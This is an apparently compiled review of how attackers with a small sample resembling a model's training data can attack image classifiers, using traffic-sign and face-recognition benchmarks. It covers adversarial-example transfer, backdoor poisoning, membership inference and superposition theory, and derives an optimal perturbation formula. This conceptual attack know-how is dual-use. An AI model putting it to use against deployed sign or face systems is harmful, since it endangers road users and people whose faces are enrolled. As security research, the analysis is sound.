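# Attackers who hold a small sample resembling the training data: evidence from traffic signs and face recognition

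## What the attacker is assumed to have, and the two benchmarks

An attacker wants a car's traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign as some other sign. The attacker has never seen the classifier's code or training images, but has a few hundred photographs of road signs taken on similar roads with a similar camera. Many published attacks in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, begin from roughly this position. The researchers give the attacker a small dataset, assume that it resembles the model's training data, and measure what the attacker can do with it. How well the results apply to real attackers depends a good deal on what "resembles" means, and researchers have meant several different things by it.

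Traffic signs and faces make a useful pair of cases because anyone can photograph road signs, but the people in a company's face database are harder to find and photograph. Outsiders may not even know who those people are.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) groups these under knowledge, capabilities and goal.

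NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the goals of disrupting a system's availability, violating its integrity and compromising privacy. The sign attacker wants to violate integrity, so that the classifier keeps running but gives a wrong answer. The usual tool is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model misclassifies it although its true class is unchanged. A backdoor also violates integrity. It is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only on chosen inputs, usually those carrying a trigger such as a small patch of pixels. One way to plant it is clean-label poisoning, which means adding altered training examples whose labels still look correct. Attacks on privacy include membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data) and model inversion (using the model to reconstruct what a class in the training data looks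 like, such as a person's face).

In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters, while in a black-box setting, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs, which may be a bare label or a full list of confidence scores. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) studies the no-box setting, in which the attacker neither has the parameters nor can query the model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, uses "black-box" more broadly to include attackers who never query the target.

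An attacker may be able to change the inputs at test time, the training data, the labels, the source code or the model itself. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later present it in the test data.

The attacker's sample, meaning the small dataset they hold, is part of their knowledge. Having 500 photographs does not let an attacker query a model or add images to its training set. Their usefulness therefore depends on the rest of the threat model, and a result from a white-box experiment may not hold for an attacker who has the same photographs but not the model. Rough knowledge can be enough for some attacks. Grosse and colleagues note that someone attacking an image classifier may manage with some images that the victim did not train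 on. For other attacks, the sample is helpful but optional. In *Inference Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) list a dataset with the same distribution as the training set as one of the optional aids for model inversion.

A feature is a property of the input that a model uses, such as a red rim or an octagonal outline. Researchers often represent a feature as a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. An attacker with white-box access can run the sample photographs through the target and read off those activations. Without that access, an attacker usually trains or downloads a surrogate model to stand in for the target. The attacker works out an adversarial example on the surrogate and tries it on the target. If it succeeds there too, the attack has transferred. According to Suya and colleagues, transfer requires that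 the surrogate's boundaries between classes lie in much the same places as the target's, and that the attack find alterations that do not depend on quirks of the surrogate. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted.

An attacker who downloads a surrogate model trained on data much like the target's benefits from that data without holding any of it. Suya and colleagues record such an attacker as having no data and instead grade the data used to train the surrogate. Without further controls, an experiment that combines a tiny sample with a powerful public model cannot show that the attack succeeded because of the sample.

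### Four assumptions about the data

Many threat models are vaguest about the attacker's data. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers by querying them. Only a few of the papers stated a threat model, so the reviewers had to reconstruct most of them from the experiments. They found that some researchers use "original data" for any sample from the training data's distribution, while others use it only for the training set itself. If half of a dataset trains the target and the attacker gets the other half, the attacker has original data only in the broader sense. Oliynyk and colleagues classified such data as original because it is much closer to the training data than data from another source would be. Suya and colleagues also group the training records with fresh records from the same distribution,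 under the name "complete overlap".

This merger obscures an important difference. An attacker with the training records knows the exact points that the model fitted, including any it memorised. Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was in the training set, so an attacker who knowingly holds that set has nothing left to infer.

A weaker assumption is that the attacker holds fresh records from the same distribution as the training data. Taken literally, this is still demanding, because the same process must have produced both sets, with matching classes, class frequencies, cameras, cropping and labelling. Much of what people call "similar data" shares only the subject matter. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, give the example of cars, which appear in both ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs,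 and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. A classifier trained on one will meet rather different pictures of cars in the other. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) relaxes the requirement further, to an attacker whose data need only be of the same kind, such as images, and may show different things under different labels.

Sometimes the attacker has data for only one class. Li, Sun and colleagues include clean-label backdoors here, because the attacker needs images only of the class that the trigger should make the classifier predict. Such an attacker may know a great deal about stop signs but nothing about how the classifier tells them from yield signs. The images can come from the target's own distribution or from somewhere else.

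| What the attacker holds | Traffic signs | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| The training records | The very images that trained the classifier | The very photographs that trained the network |
| Other records from the same distribution | Images of other signs from the same drives, with the same camera and cropping | Photographs that the same process collected and the developer left out of training |
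| The same subject from another source | Phone pictures of German signs | Social-media portraits, for a network trained on passport photographs |
| One class only | Stop signs | Photographs of one person |

### How small, and with which labels

"Small" has no agreed meaning either. Li, Guo and Chen gave their attacker at most 20 images from two classes, including the image to be altered, and ten face photographs for each adversarial example in an attack on a commercial celebrity-recognition service. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used 500 or 1,000 images to train surrogates for a traffic-sign classifier. In several preliminary backdoor tests by Li, Sun and colleagues, the attacker altered 500 or 1,000 images, 1% or 2% of the training set. The largest samples here are in the model-copying attacks reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues.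 Most of those attacks sent fewer than 50,000 queries, with between 0.01 and 1 query for every image in the target's training set, so the attacker's sample can be as large as the training set itself.

Suya and colleagues say an attacker has enough data when it can train a model good enough to help the attack, and they don't set a specific number. This definition is sensible, but it makes the threshold depend on the task. They also point out that the literature lacks experiments that vary the amount of data and measure the effect on the attack. Because each paper uses a fixed sample size, a reader cannot tell whether half as many images would have been enough.

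The attacker's sample may also lack labels. Li, Guo and Chen tried training methods that need no labels, such as reconstructing an image from a rotated or shuffled copy, and one that needs each image labelled as one of two classes. In Papernot and colleagues' work, the attacker has unlabelled images and gets labels by querying the target. Those labels include the target's mistakes, which is not a problem for an attacker who wants to imitate it. Without queries, the attacker must label the images by hand. Road signs can be labelled in minutes using the highway code. Labelling faces can require knowing strangers' names, although sorting photographs into "same person" and "different person" is easier and is sometimes enough for an attack.

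### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, is a public collection of cropped colour photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. Its standard release has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Security researchers have used it heavily. Oliynyk and colleagues found it in 13 of the 47 papers they examined, and four simpler datasets of digits, clothes and everyday objects appeared in more.

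Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built the traffic-sign dataset from about ten hours of video, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They recorded it with one model of camera while driving on various types of German road in the daytime, in March, October and November 2010. From the video they extracted and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. Each time the car passed a sign, the camera captured a run of about 5 to 250 frames, depending on the car's speed, which they call a track. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 frames, then classes with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced frames from every remaining track. This left about 51,840 images of some 1,700 signs. Each sign in the dataset occurs in only one track, according to the download page of its host, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum.

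Dividing by 30 gives the number of different signs, which is about 1,300 for the 39,209 training images and about 420 for the test images. The variety in an attacker's 500 images therefore depends on how they were chosen. Images taken in order from the training folders, where the frames of a track are stored together, might show 17 signs, while images taken at random would show several hundred.

The classes also vary in size. About a third of all the images are speed limits, while a class that barely met the minimum of nine tracks has 270 images, half a percent of the total. A random draw of 500 images would contain two or three from such a class. An attacker can therefore have a sample that represents the whole distribution well and still know almost nothing about particular signs, possibly including the one they care about.

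The tracks also affect how researchers should divide the data, because frames from the middle of a track can be nearly identical. Stallkamp and colleagues therefore assigned whole tracks at random to either the training set or the test set, since two sets with frames of the same sign would not be statistically independent. They also shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out the class of one frame from its neighbours. They criticised earlier work, including a study that reported 95.5% accuracy on some 36,000 images of Spanish signs. That study used a random split that preserved only the proportions of the classes, which left it unclear whether the training and test sets were independent.

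The 2011 competition shows how strongly errors can be correlated within a track. The best entry, a committee of neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. A single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of its errors, because half of the frames in that track were badly overexposed. If frames of one sign fail together, they can be expected to succeed together as well, so a model that has seen one frame of a sign in training should be more likely to classify the others correctly.

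Suppose a researcher randomly assigns each official training image to a training part with a probability of 80% or to a held-out part with a probability of 20%. On average, a held-out frame will have about 23 of the 29 other frames of its track in the training part, and the chance that it has none there is practically zero. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) divided the 39,209 images in these proportions, into 31,367 and 7,842, but did not state whether it kept tracks whole. Its network reached 99.90% on the held-out images before any attack. That high figure may be due to better networks than those of 2011, to shared tracks, or to both, and we cannot tell which from the figure alone.

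When the held-out part goes to an attacker, a careless split changes the threat model by giving the attacker near-copies of the training records, instead of the different records from the same distribution that the attacker is assumed to have. This probably makes most attacks look more effective than they are, and makes membership inference results especially hard to interpret, because a "non-member" may be a picture taken a fraction of a second after a member.

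Papernot and colleagues avoided that problem by taking the attacker's images from the official test set, so none of the signs had appeared in the target's training data. A milder form of the problem remains. Because the test images are shuffled, the first 500 should include at least one image of about 70% of the signs in the test set, and the first 1,000 should include more than 90%. Papernot and colleagues then made their adversarial examples from the same test set, so for most of those images the attacker already had another image of the same sign.

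### Face recognition and its three tasks

"Face recognition" covers several tasks, which differ in the sample an attacker needs. In closed-set classification, each person is a class, and the system assigns every photograph one name from a fixed list. This is the same problem as GTSRB, with people in place of signs.

In verification the system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored picture. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) places the core of the task in extracting features that tell faces apart. The network turns each photograph x into an embedding f(x), a vector of numbers, and the system compares the two vectors. A common measure is the cosine similarity

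cos(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The system accepts the pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker may want to push two photographs of one person below the threshold or lift photographs of two people above it.

In identification, the system compares one photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the closest match, or nobody if no match is close enough. A police watchlist works like this. Adding someone to the gallery means storing one more embedding, without changing the network.

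Verification and identification therefore involve up to three groups of people: those whose photographs trained the network, those enrolled in the system, and those whose photographs the attacker holds. The groups can overlap or be separate, so it is worth checking which ones overlap in each experiment.

The datasets mostly consist of public photographs, with several pictures per person. CelebA, for instance, has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about 20 each, according to *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of data-reconstruction attacks that shares its short title with the review by Suya and colleagues. Researchers often train a network on one collection and test it on another. Li, Guo and Chen attacked 2,110 photographs of more than 400 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test collection, after checking that none of them had been used to train the target models. *DiffMI* (2025),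 a study of reconstructing faces from embeddings, also uses no model trained on LFW.

With faces, experimenters use two kinds of sample from "the same distribution": new photographs of the people in the training data, and photographs of different people taken and selected in the same way. *SoK* usually splits a dataset into disjoint parts. In one test, the target gets the first five classes of a dataset and the other five are kept separate. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), the attacker has a stolen database of protected embeddings and a public set of face images that does not overlap with that database.

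Whether a sample counts as resembling the training data depends on the task. A closed-set face classifier treats each person as a class, so a sample of strangers contains none of the right classes and does not meet the definition. A verification network has to work on people who were not in its training data, so a sample of strangers can match its training distribution very well. Road signs avoid this ambiguity because many physical signs share one class, and an attacker who photographs a new stop sign still has an example of the right class, whereas each person is both the class and the object. The distinction determines how hard the attacker's job is in practice, since pictures of faces are easy to find but pictures of the particular people in a private training set may not be.

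Public face datasets also overlap with one another. *Have I Seen You?* (2026) tried to identify which dataset a given model was trained on and sometimes picked the wrong one, possibly because CelebA, CASIA-WebFace and WebFace42M share samples. A real attacker, or a researcher simulating one, who downloads a different dataset may therefore hold some of the training records without knowing it.

### A slice of the same dataset

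In benchmark studies, the attacker's sample is usually part of the dataset that trained the target. Suya and colleagues found that, for attackers who cannot query the target, the most studied setting was complete overlap between the attacker's data and the training data. This is mostly for convenience, because researchers already have the dataset cropped and labelled.

A slice fits the assumption more closely than anything a person could collect in the field. Two slices of GTSRB share the camera, the three months of 2010, the view from a moving car, the 10% margin around each sign, the labelling software and the rule of 30 frames per track. Someone photographing signs in a German town with a phone today would match their design but hardly any of these other conditions. For faces, Li, Guo and Chen aligned all their photographs with the same detector and resized them to 112 by 112 pixels, and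 an outsider would have to guess the equivalent steps in a private system.

Suya and colleagues judge that real attackers can probably gather plenty of roughly similar images from the internet but are unlikely to be able to sample a target's private distribution. As of 2023, they knew of no attack that assumed ample data with partial or no overlap. Two years later, Oliynyk and colleagues found that the least developed assumption about data was still that the attacker has data on the same subject from another source. They suspected that this assumption may be the most practical one for images.

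A close match between the attacker's sample and the training data seems to matter more for some attacks than for others. Papernot and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, giving the attacker first 150 images from the benchmark's test set and then 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The share of adversarial examples that fooled the target fell modestly, from 84.24% to 78.72%, and part of the drop may come from the smaller number of digits. Backdoors seem more sensitive to the match. Li, Sun and colleagues found that backdoors succeeded less often as more of the poisoned images came from ImageNet and fewer from CIFAR-10, the dataset that the victim would be tested on.

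So a success rate from a slice can reasonably be treated as an upper estimate of what the same attack would achieve with a field sample of the same size. Failures are more informative than successes, because an attack that fails with a perfectly matched sample is unlikely to do better with a worse one. A slice is realistic in some cases, though. If a developer has announced that it trained on a public dataset, the attacker can download the same files. A slice is also realistic for identity photographs, because they follow a fixed format and strangers' passport pictures look much alike. Grosse and colleagues questioned 271 practitioners about how often outsiders can access the data of working systems.

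## Theory: what a small sample reveals about a model's features

Elementary statistics gives a rough idea of how much an attacker can learn about the target from a few hundred images. It shows how accurately a sample of a given size locates the difference between two classes, and how often the sample misses a class entirely. It is harder to say whether what the attacker learns will apply to a model they have never seen, because that depends on why adversarial examples exist, which researchers have not settled.

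### The direction from one class to another

If the attacker can turn each image into a list of d numbers, by running it through the target or a public network, the images of each sign form a cloud of points in d-dimensional space. The line between the centres of two clouds is a natural first guess at a feature direction, because points that move along it look less like one sign and more like the other.

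Researchers who study the insides of networks use averages in much the same way. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small, an early language model. For each value of a property, the team subtracted the overall average activation from the average for that value and took the difference as a direction. These directions passed three tests of whether the model relied on them, though the team knew beforehand which properties mattered for the task.

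An attacker has to estimate the two centres from n images of each class. Let Δ be the distance between the true centres, and assume that the images scatter independently around them with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The difference between the two sample averages is then the true difference plus an error with variance 2σ²/n per coordinate. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the error comes to about 2σ²d/n. In many dimensions the error is nearly at right angles to the true difference, so by Pythagoras' theorem the estimate has length √(Δ² + 2σ²d/n). The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is therefore about

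Δ / √(Δ² + 2σ²d/n).

An estimate with a cosine near 0 is useless. The table uses Δ = 8 and σ = 1. The last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, has 512 activations, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

| Images per class | Cosine with 512 activations | Cosine with 3,072 pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With six times as many dimensions, the attacker needs six times as many images for the same accuracy, so matching 50 images per class in activation space takes 300 in pixel space. A good feature extractor therefore reduces the number of images the attacker needs, probably by more than the table shows. The table uses the same Δ and σ in both columns, but a trained network also moves the classes further apart relative to the noise.

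A poor estimate can still be useful, and most of the benefit of a larger sample comes from the first few dozen images. If the target scores images by their position along the true line, a push in the estimated direction changes the score by only a fraction of what an equal push in the true direction would. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. With five images per class, the attacker must push about twice as far as someone who knows the true direction. With 50 images the attacker must push about 15% farther, and with 500 about 2% farther.

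This illustration assumes idealised noise and is an easy case, since with Δ = 8 a classifier that knew the true centres would misclassify only about 3 images in 100,000. It also assumes that the images are independent, which GTSRB frames are not. If frames from the same track shared 90% of their variation, two complete tracks of a sign, or 60 images, would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent images. With two such classes, the cosine in 512 dimensions would be about 0.35 instead of 0.89.

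A more serious problem is that the target may not use the line between the centres. When the images vary more in some directions than in others, a good classifier gives extra weight to the directions in which they vary little. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two clouds with centres at μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary together. The best classifier for these clouds predicts the class of an image x from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. A direction in which the classes differ only slightly can therefore matter a great deal if images of the same class hardly differ along it.

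To find such directions, the attacker has to estimate Σ as well as the centres. In 512 dimensions, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries. Fifty images from each class show variation in at most 98 independent directions, so the attacker would have to guess the rest or make simplifying assumptions. The attacker therefore needs far fewer images to find the large differences between classes than to find the subtle ones, which a small perturbation may have to exploit.

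Finding a direction in the activations does not prove that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input are easy to read from the activations of even a random, untrained network. An attacker can test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activations and watching the output, but this requires access to the model, not just the images.

### Classes that the sample misses

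An attacker cannot estimate the centre of a class without any images of it. If a class makes up a fraction p of the data, then n random draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

About three-quarters of GTSRB's tracks are in the training set, so a class with the minimum of nine tracks has about seven training tracks, or 210 of the 39,209 training images. A random sample of 100 images has a 58% chance of containing no images of that class, and a sample of 500 has a 7% chance. The attacker needs about 560 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

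One image is hardly enough to estimate a centre. To get five images of the class on average, the attacker must draw about 930 at random, and to get 50 they must draw about 9,300, nearly a quarter of the training set. An attacker who chooses what to photograph needs only 2,150 pictures to get 50 of each of the 43 signs, or 100 pictures if they care about only two signs. Here, a sample is more useful if it doesn't match the training set's class frequencies, even though this breaks the assumption that both come from the same distribution.

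Faces are a harder case. For a closed-set classifier of the 10,177 people in CelebA, 500 random photographs would cover about 490 people, or fewer than 5%. The attacker would need about 30,500 photographs for a 95% chance of including any particular person. Even the complete dataset has fewer than 50 pictures of most people.

In practice, an attacker who wants to impersonate someone looks for pictures of that person rather than drawing a random sample. When attacking a verification system, they can learn from photographs of strangers which general features the network uses to tell faces apart, but not where a particular enrolled person's embedding lies.

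### Why models trained on different data share weaknesses

So far the attacker has been able to measure activations in the target model or a similar one. If the attacker cannot access the target, an attack developed on another model has to transfer to it. It is not obvious why this would work, since the two models may have different architectures and training images. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because of the data.

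"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this remains true after an adversary has changed every image in the most damaging way allowed. Useful features that are not robust help classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make them indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not penalize a classifier for using these non-robust features.

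To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images very slightly so that a standard classifier took each one for a different class, then labelled each image with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled. They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The networks were right 63.3% of the time when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. When every image of a class got the same wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%, although everything visible in the training images was paired with the wrong label. The small alterations must therefore have contained information about the classes.

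This leads to an explanation of transfer, which rests on three premises:

1. The data distribution contains features that are useful but non-robust.
2. Ordinary training leads a model to use them.
3. Models trained on independent samples from that distribution learn similar non-robust features and use them in similar ways.

If all three premises hold, a perturbation that reverses these features in one model should often reverse them in another. A small sample makes the third premise less likely to hold, because a surrogate trained on so few images, unlike a downloaded one trained on far more, may not learn the target's features.

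Weak features are hard to identify from a small sample. Suppose a feature's usefulness, the average of y·f(x), is 0.1. With 400 labelled images, the standard error of that average is about 0.05, so someone who already suspected the feature could just about confirm it. Training, however, searches through a huge number of possible features at once. Among several thousand independent features with no real connection to the label, the best would show a correlation of nearly 0.2 by chance. A surrogate trained on 400 images will therefore learn many accidental patterns that the target does not share. Strong features are much easier to distinguish from chance, since a usefulness of 0.5 is ten standard errors from zero.

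Ilyas and colleagues did not test small samples. They altered pictures from the original classifier's own training set, and they relied on earlier studies for evidence of transfer between models with separate training sets. In their own experiment on architecture, they trained five types of network on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. They also mention that Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn the classes from them. This fits the theory, but it also shows that non-robust features do not cause every adversarial example.

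Face recognition offers some direct evidence that the amount of data matters. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018) reports that the size of the surrogate's training set affected transfer more than the surrogate's architecture did, though the gains shrank as the set grew. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) notes that attackers usually have far less data than the companies behind commercial image services, and describes compensating by adding transformed copies of the images or by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels. Adversarial training is a slightly odd remedy on Ilyas and colleagues' account, because it discourages the surrogate from using the features that are supposed to transfer. Perhaps it mostly removes the surrogate's accidental patterns, but the theory does not predict which effect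 will be larger.

### Superposition and interference

Newer work looks for the source of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features, which plays no part in Ilyas and colleagues' definitions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which it called superposition. In one example, a network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

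A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. Suppose that feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, and that the network's activation vector is the sum h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. A later layer that tries to read feature j by projecting h onto its direction gets

vⱼᵀh = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), with the sum over all i other than j.

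The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so the interference is usually small enough for the network to filter out. An attacker can instead activate many overlapping features slightly, choosing the signs so that all their contributions add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the same numbers serve as an example here. If the 100 directions are spread evenly, the squared overlaps between one feature and the other 99 add up to 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. Suppose each feature has its own input and the attacker may change the inputs by a fixed total length. The attacker can then move a feature's readout twice as far by changing only the 99 unrelated inputs as by changing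 the feature's own input. This calculation ignores the filtering, which makes the attack harder in a real network.

The perturbation looks like noise to a person because most of the features it changes are unrelated to the target class and only share dimensions with it. Knowing the features of a stop sign and a speed limit sign may therefore not be enough to find the best perturbation from one to the other, because it may involve features that neither sign has.

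### The best perturbation, and when it transfers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an ICML paper, worked out the best perturbation for a simple linear network. The network compresses an input x into h = W_e x and gives each class c the score w_cᵀh, where w_c is the direction along which it reads that class. An attacker wants to raise the score of class k relative to class j. A perturbation δ changes the difference between the two scores by

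(w_k − w_j)ᵀW_e δ.

This is the inner product of δ with the vector W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). For a perturbation of fixed length, an inner product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the best choice is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

The difference w_k − w_j gives the direction to move inside the network, and W_eᵀ converts it into changes to the input. If other classes' directions overlap with w_k − w_j, the perturbation also changes the inputs to those classes. The formula covers only two classes at a time, so pushing an input from j towards k may move it into a third class between them.

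To test the formula, Stevinson and colleagues invented a task in which each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the right answer is the class whose block has the largest sum. They could recompute the true class after every attack, so they could exclude inputs where it had changed. They ran a standard attack that improves the perturbation step by step, and compared the resulting perturbations with the formula's predictions. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, the cosine was about 0.

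These high cosines mainly confirm the mathematics, because in a linear network an attack that follows the gradient should find roughly the best direction whether or not features overlap. An independent replication found this, with cosines of about 1.00. When its network had a separate dimension for every class, attacks aimed at a chosen class still matched the formula, although they failed to change the answer. Random directions that happened to succeed also had cosines of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 with the best perturbation in the three set-ups, so any successful attack has to point at least partly in that direction.

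Experiments that vary the overlap give better evidence for interference. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. In the replication, it fell from 100% to 18.7%. In this toy setting, at least, fitting more classes into the same number of dimensions makes a network easier to attack.

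The formula computes the best perturbation from W_e and the class directions, which are the toy network's weights, and uses no images. An attacker who has only a small sample of images therefore cannot compute this perturbation. The sample can help only through a surrogate whose features happen to be arranged in the same way as the target's.

If the surrogate's directions are a rotated copy of the target's, all the angles and overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation. For a rotation Q, (QW_e)ᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), because QᵀQ is the identity. An attacker therefore doesn't need the target's internal coordinates, as long as the surrogate has the same feature structure.

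Stevinson and colleagues then asked what makes two networks arrive at the same structure. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others.

| Which classes' inputs tend to be active together | Similarity of class arrangements, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
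| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours in a ring of all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The 5% figure matters more than the 98% because it shows that data from the same distribution is not enough by itself for transfer. In every row, both networks learned from the same distribution, so the surrogate fully met the usual assumption about the attacker's data. Yet transfer almost never happened when nothing in the data favoured one arrangement over another. The distribution also has to contain relationships between classes that push different networks towards the same solution.

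Real images seem to have many such relationships, since cats resemble dogs more than trucks, and speed-limit signs differ from one another only in their digits. The replication confirmed that transfer increases as the arrangements become more similar, though its figures for paired and ring-shaped data differed from the original ones. It also found that classes which occur together can point in nearly the same direction when space is short, whereas Stevinson and colleagues had expected them to spread apart, which would reduce interference.

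Stevinson and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set or give the surrogate a smaller one, so these experiments don't show how much data a surrogate needs before its feature structure matches the target's. The idealised clouds from earlier illustrate the problem. Two classes might have centres whose true cosine, measured from the overall average, is 0.3, and which lie far enough out that two classes at right angles would be 8 apart. Estimated from 50 images of each class in 512 dimensions, the cosine would be about 0.23. With five images of each, it would be about 0.07, not far above the random scatter of 0.04. Noise makes related classes look unrelated, so a very small sample hides the overlaps that the attacker needs to know. A surrogate trained on the same images could do better or worse than this, depending on what else it has learned from.

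### From toy networks to image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on four collections of small photographs, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores to control how much the class directions had to overlap. They then used only the weights of the final layer to predict how an attack from one class towards another would affect every other class, and compared the predictions with real attacks.

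On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The theory therefore works best in networks that are too inaccurate to deploy, since the two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 89.3% with ten dimensions. However, networks do not always use all their available dimensions. In a version without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

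None of these tests used traffic signs or faces, but the number of classes suggests that the two tasks differ. A sign classifier has 43 classes, so a final layer with 512 dimensions can keep all the class directions at right angles, though training may still make them overlap. A closed-set classifier for the 10,177 people in CelebA would have about 20 classes per dimension in a layer of that size, so its class directions would have to overlap. Finer features, such as edges and textures, may overlap in either network.

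The image networks also arranged the classes very similarly across random starting points. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps in different networks ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. This is encouraging for an attacker who wants to build a matching surrogate, but all those networks were trained on the full training set.

Gorton and Lewis make the strongest claim about superposition, that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their toy networks, the number of features per dimension correlated at about 0.99 with vulnerability to one type of attack, and adversarial training reduced that number. In a real network, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by training sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet-18 with different degrees of robustness. These autoencoders rebuild a network's activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. The activations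 of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and watch the effect on robustness. Shi and colleagues add that other differences between the networks might explain the easier rebuilding.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Using the same kind of toy network, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70. This is not very surprising, because the permitted perturbation was several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take. The result shows that the two theories are compatible, but it is weaker evidence that real networks behave this way.

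*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found, by contrast, that adversarial training can either lower or raise the number of effective features in trained image classifiers. If superposition caused vulnerability, the number should fall. The paper counts effective features by taking each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and computing F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Ten directions with equal shares give F = 10, while one with 91% and nine with 1% each give F of about 1.6. Adversarial training lowered F for difficult tasks and small networks, by up to 60% on ten-class problems. But with only two classes F rose to as much as twice its original value, and in the later layers of a ResNet-18 it rose up to fourfold, even as the networks became more robust.

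The count depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons, not as a literal number of features. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that networks with more overlapping features are more vulnerable. The arrangement of the features probably matters more than their number, as the formula for the best perturbation also implies. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. An attacker whose sample reveals some overlaps therefore cannot assume that it has revealed the most important weakness.

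### Combining features by hand

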